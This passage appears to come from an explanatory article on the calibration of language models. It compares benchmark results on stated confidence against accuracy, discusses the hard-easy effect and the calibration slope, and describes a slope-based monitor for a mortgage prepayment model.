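| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (reasoning) | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
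| GPT-o3 (reasoning) | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

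Almost all the models guessed about equally well, close to the best possible average of 56.8%. But the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

Because the guesses were nearly as good as possible, a model that kept the same confidence throughout would have a value of about 1 in the last column, and a model whose confidence fell as fast as its chances of being right would have 0. Claude Haiku 3, at 0.996, is close to a real example of the classifier that always gives 80%, since on average its confidence did not fall as the questions got harder.

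A model can have a lower ECE than another even though its confidence follows difficulty less well. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.085 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.098, but GPT-4o's overconfidence rose about three times as fast with difficulty (0.604 against 0.192). Gemini 2.5 Flash was too confident by about 10 points on average, and an operator could remove much of that by lowering all its probabilities. GPT-4o was too confident by only 5 points on average, but a single correction of this kind would leave it overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

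LifeEval covers a single kind of question, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The comparison between reasoning models and the rest is also uncontrolled, since the two groups differ in size, age and maker. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study groups with the non-reasoning models, did better than Claude Sonnet 4 in the last column.

### Newer models and real events

LifeEval tested models from 2024 and 2025. Later studies test newer models, but they mostly compare different kinds of question instead of raising difficulty in measured steps.

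ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions in four categories. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the study, was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Its Brier score of 0.367 was much worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing and stating 25%. So a newer model is not necessarily better calibrated.

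ProbabilityBench is closer in design to LifeEval. Models estimate the probability of an outcome from a short memo, such as a company's credit review, and the designers know the exact probability. Among 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other two domains. The designers can make cases harder by withholding facts from the memo, but they compared the 16 models at only one of the three difficulty levels, so the results don't show how each model's error changes with difficulty.

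Overconfidence can be extreme on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved. In 71% of pairs made up of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher probability. This figure, called the AUROC, would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to success.

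Good confidence tracks more than difficulty, because a model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared attempts at questions of equal difficulty and found an average AUROC of 0.74.

Forecasts of real events can be checked against outcomes that no model could have memorised. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in models' probabilities for football matches. When it grouped each model's forecasts by confidence rank, the favoured result occurred in 49.8% of matches in the least confident group and 73.1% in the most confident.

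Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested agents built on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 events. The best three scored slightly above prediction-market prices on the 54 questions that had them. On about a quarter of all questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Only the outcomes define this group, so its size isn't evidence of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 75% to every event would also do worse than 50% on the quarter of events that didn't happen, and its Brier score would be 0.1875, close to the leading agents' 0.18. The wrong forecasts are still worth reading for their causes.

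*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 on 300 events from the prediction market Kalshi, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, although 60% of the events resolved "no" and 65% of its yes-or-no answers were correct. It probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. If so, much of its ECE comes from treating that figure as the probability of "yes".

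### Language as a group

An operator can nearly always identify the language of a question in advance. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared English with 16 African languages on translated exam questions, using seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probability that a model assigned to its answer had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

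The models were also right about half as often in the African languages, so the gap could reflect weaker confidence or simply harder questions. Grimbly tried to separate these explanations in two ways. Restricting the English set to its hardest questions, so that accuracy matched the African languages, brought the gap close to zero because confidence also ranked those English answers poorly. Comparing questions that were equally difficult in English left 54% to 91% of the gap. But accuracy was still lower in the African languages at nearly every level of difficulty, so Grimbly concludes that neither comparison settles which explanation is right. A difficulty score made for one group may not measure difficulty in another.

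Suppose a model sends its least confident answers to a person until its error rate on the rest is no higher than its error rate in English. It could then answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions itself, compared with 50.8% if its confidence ranked the same answers perfectly. Recalibrating each language separately cut the average ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share was still only 7.5%, because recalibration changes the confidence values without changing their order.

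### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect: overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. The simplest explanation, which Michael and colleagues favour, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. When a task gets harder, accuracy falls by the full amount but confidence only partly responds. If confidence moves by a fraction b of any change in accuracy, and is right on average, then

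$$\text{overconfidence} = (1-b)\,(\text{average accuracy} - \text{accuracy on this task})$$

This difference is positive for hard tasks and negative for easy ones, even without a general bias towards overconfidence. It needn't be a mistake, because a forecaster who can't judge difficulty well should stay close to the average. The 80% classifier with no useful inputs is the extreme case.

Between LifeEval's hardest and easiest settings, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points and average confidence by 46, so b was about 0.56. Noise doesn't explain everything, because the formula predicts that confidence and true probability are equal at the average, about 53%, but on a straight line between those two settings they would be equal at about 66%. The models were also too confident in general, and most of this overconfidence came from the non-reasoning models.

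Other explanations may account for that part. People may overrate themselves because it is pleasant, but that explanation is hard to apply to a language model. Human raters, however, may prefer answers that sound sure, and training on their preferences could raise a model's stated confidence. Michael and colleagues also point to unknown unknowns, which are relevant facts that a model lacks and whose absence it doesn't detect. Either could explain why confidence is too high overall, but unlike the noise account, neither readily explains why the models were underconfident on the easiest questions.

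Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, compare models with people who lack the skill to see how unskilled they are. Their most striking case is Kimi K2, with an accuracy of 23.3% and an ECE of 0.726. A model with the same accuracy that stated 96% confidence in every answer would have the same ECE, however well it could judge itself on other tasks. The figures therefore show severe overconfidence, but not that it comes from an inability to recognize poor performance.

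Noise can also produce the opposite pattern, depending on how the analyst groups the cases. Suppose every case has an 80% chance of being right, and a model states 70% or 90% with equal probability. If the analyst groups the cases by difficulty, the model's average confidence matches its accuracy, but if the analyst groups them by stated confidence, the model is 10 points overconfident at 90% and 10 points underconfident at 70%. An analyst therefore needs to group the cases both ways.

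### The calibration slope

The calibration slope measures whether differences in stated probability match differences in outcomes. It works with log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 1.39. The analyst fits

$$\text{log-odds of the event} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{stated log-odds}$$

The intercept α shifts all the probabilities up or down together, and β is the slope. For correct probabilities, α = 0 and β = 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities differ too much, and a slope above 1 means that they differ too little.

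| Stated confidence, easy / hard | Accuracy, easy / hard | Slope β |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 65% | 95% / 65% | 1 |
| 99% / 50% | 95% / 65% | 0.5 |
| 87.5% / 72.5% | 95% / 65% | 2.4 |
| 90% or 70% at random | 80% / 80% | 0 |
| 80% / 80% | 95% / 65% | cannot be calculated |

In Nel's results, for example, events to which Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average probability of 94.6% happened 70% of the time, and those to which it gave an average of 5.4% happened 19.4% of the time. A fit to all ten confidence bins gives a slope of about 0.5, so the differences between its stated probabilities were about twice as large as they should have been.

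The last row of the table has no slope because the stated confidence never changes. Adding a difficulty measure d to the fit removes the problem:

$$\text{log-odds of the event} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{stated log-odds} + \gamma\,d$$

If γ isn't zero, the difficulty measure contains information that the stated confidence doesn't. For the 80% classifier, with d equal to 1 for hard claims, γ is −2.3.

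### Separating the slope from the overall rate

In deployment, the overall frequency of an event can change while the slope stays the same. Xu's mortgage monitor, described earlier, separates frequency from slope by taking the number of loans repaid early each month as given and using only which loans they were.

Suppose exactly one of three loans is repaid, and the model had given them repayment probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%. The chance that a particular loan is the one repaid is proportional to its stated odds raised to the power β.

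| Slope β | 1% loan | 2% loan | 4% loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 28% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If a wave of refinancing doubled the odds for all three loans, the factor of two would cancel and the table would stay the same. For a whole month, with m repayments, the probability that they are a particular set of loans is

$$\frac{e^{\beta T}}{Z_m(\beta)}$$

where T is the sum of the stated log-odds of the loans in the set, and Z_m(β) adds up the same expression over every possible set of m loans. The intercept α has dropped out. The ratio of this probability under a lower slope to its value under the slope being tested is a fair bet, and Xu multiplies these ratios month by month into an e-value.

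Fitting the slope with the intercept held fixed gives misleading results. Early repayments are rare, so stated log-odds are far below zero, and a lower slope raises all the predicted probabilities. If repayments doubled, the fitted slope would therefore fall by roughly 0.2, even if the model separated loans as well as before. In Xu's data, the slope fitted this way correlated at −0.96 with the intercept, as it did in simulations where the true slope never changed.

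The more common practice of watching the monthly AUROC also causes unnecessary worry. Xu simulated which loans were repaid each month while keeping the slope constant. For the model that Xu retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUROC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025. Most of the monthly movement in AUROC is therefore compatible with an unchanged slope.

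For the retrained model, the slope was 0.759 in 2001–2003, before monitoring began. The monitor that gave no alarm for either model from 2016 to 2025 tested for a slope below 0.646. The more sensitive rule, which did give alarms, starts a new range of plausible slopes every month and gives an alarm when the ranges no longer overlap. In simulations with a constant slope of 0.759, this rule gave a false alarm within 116 months in 1.6% of runs for the frozen model and 4.1% for the retrained one.

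These calculations treat loans in the same month as independent once the month's general level is fixed. If borrowers in one region all refinance together, the evidence will look stronger than it is. The method also works only if scores differ between loans. If a model gave every loan the same probability, each possible set of repaid loans would be equally likely under every slope, and the e-value would stay at 1.
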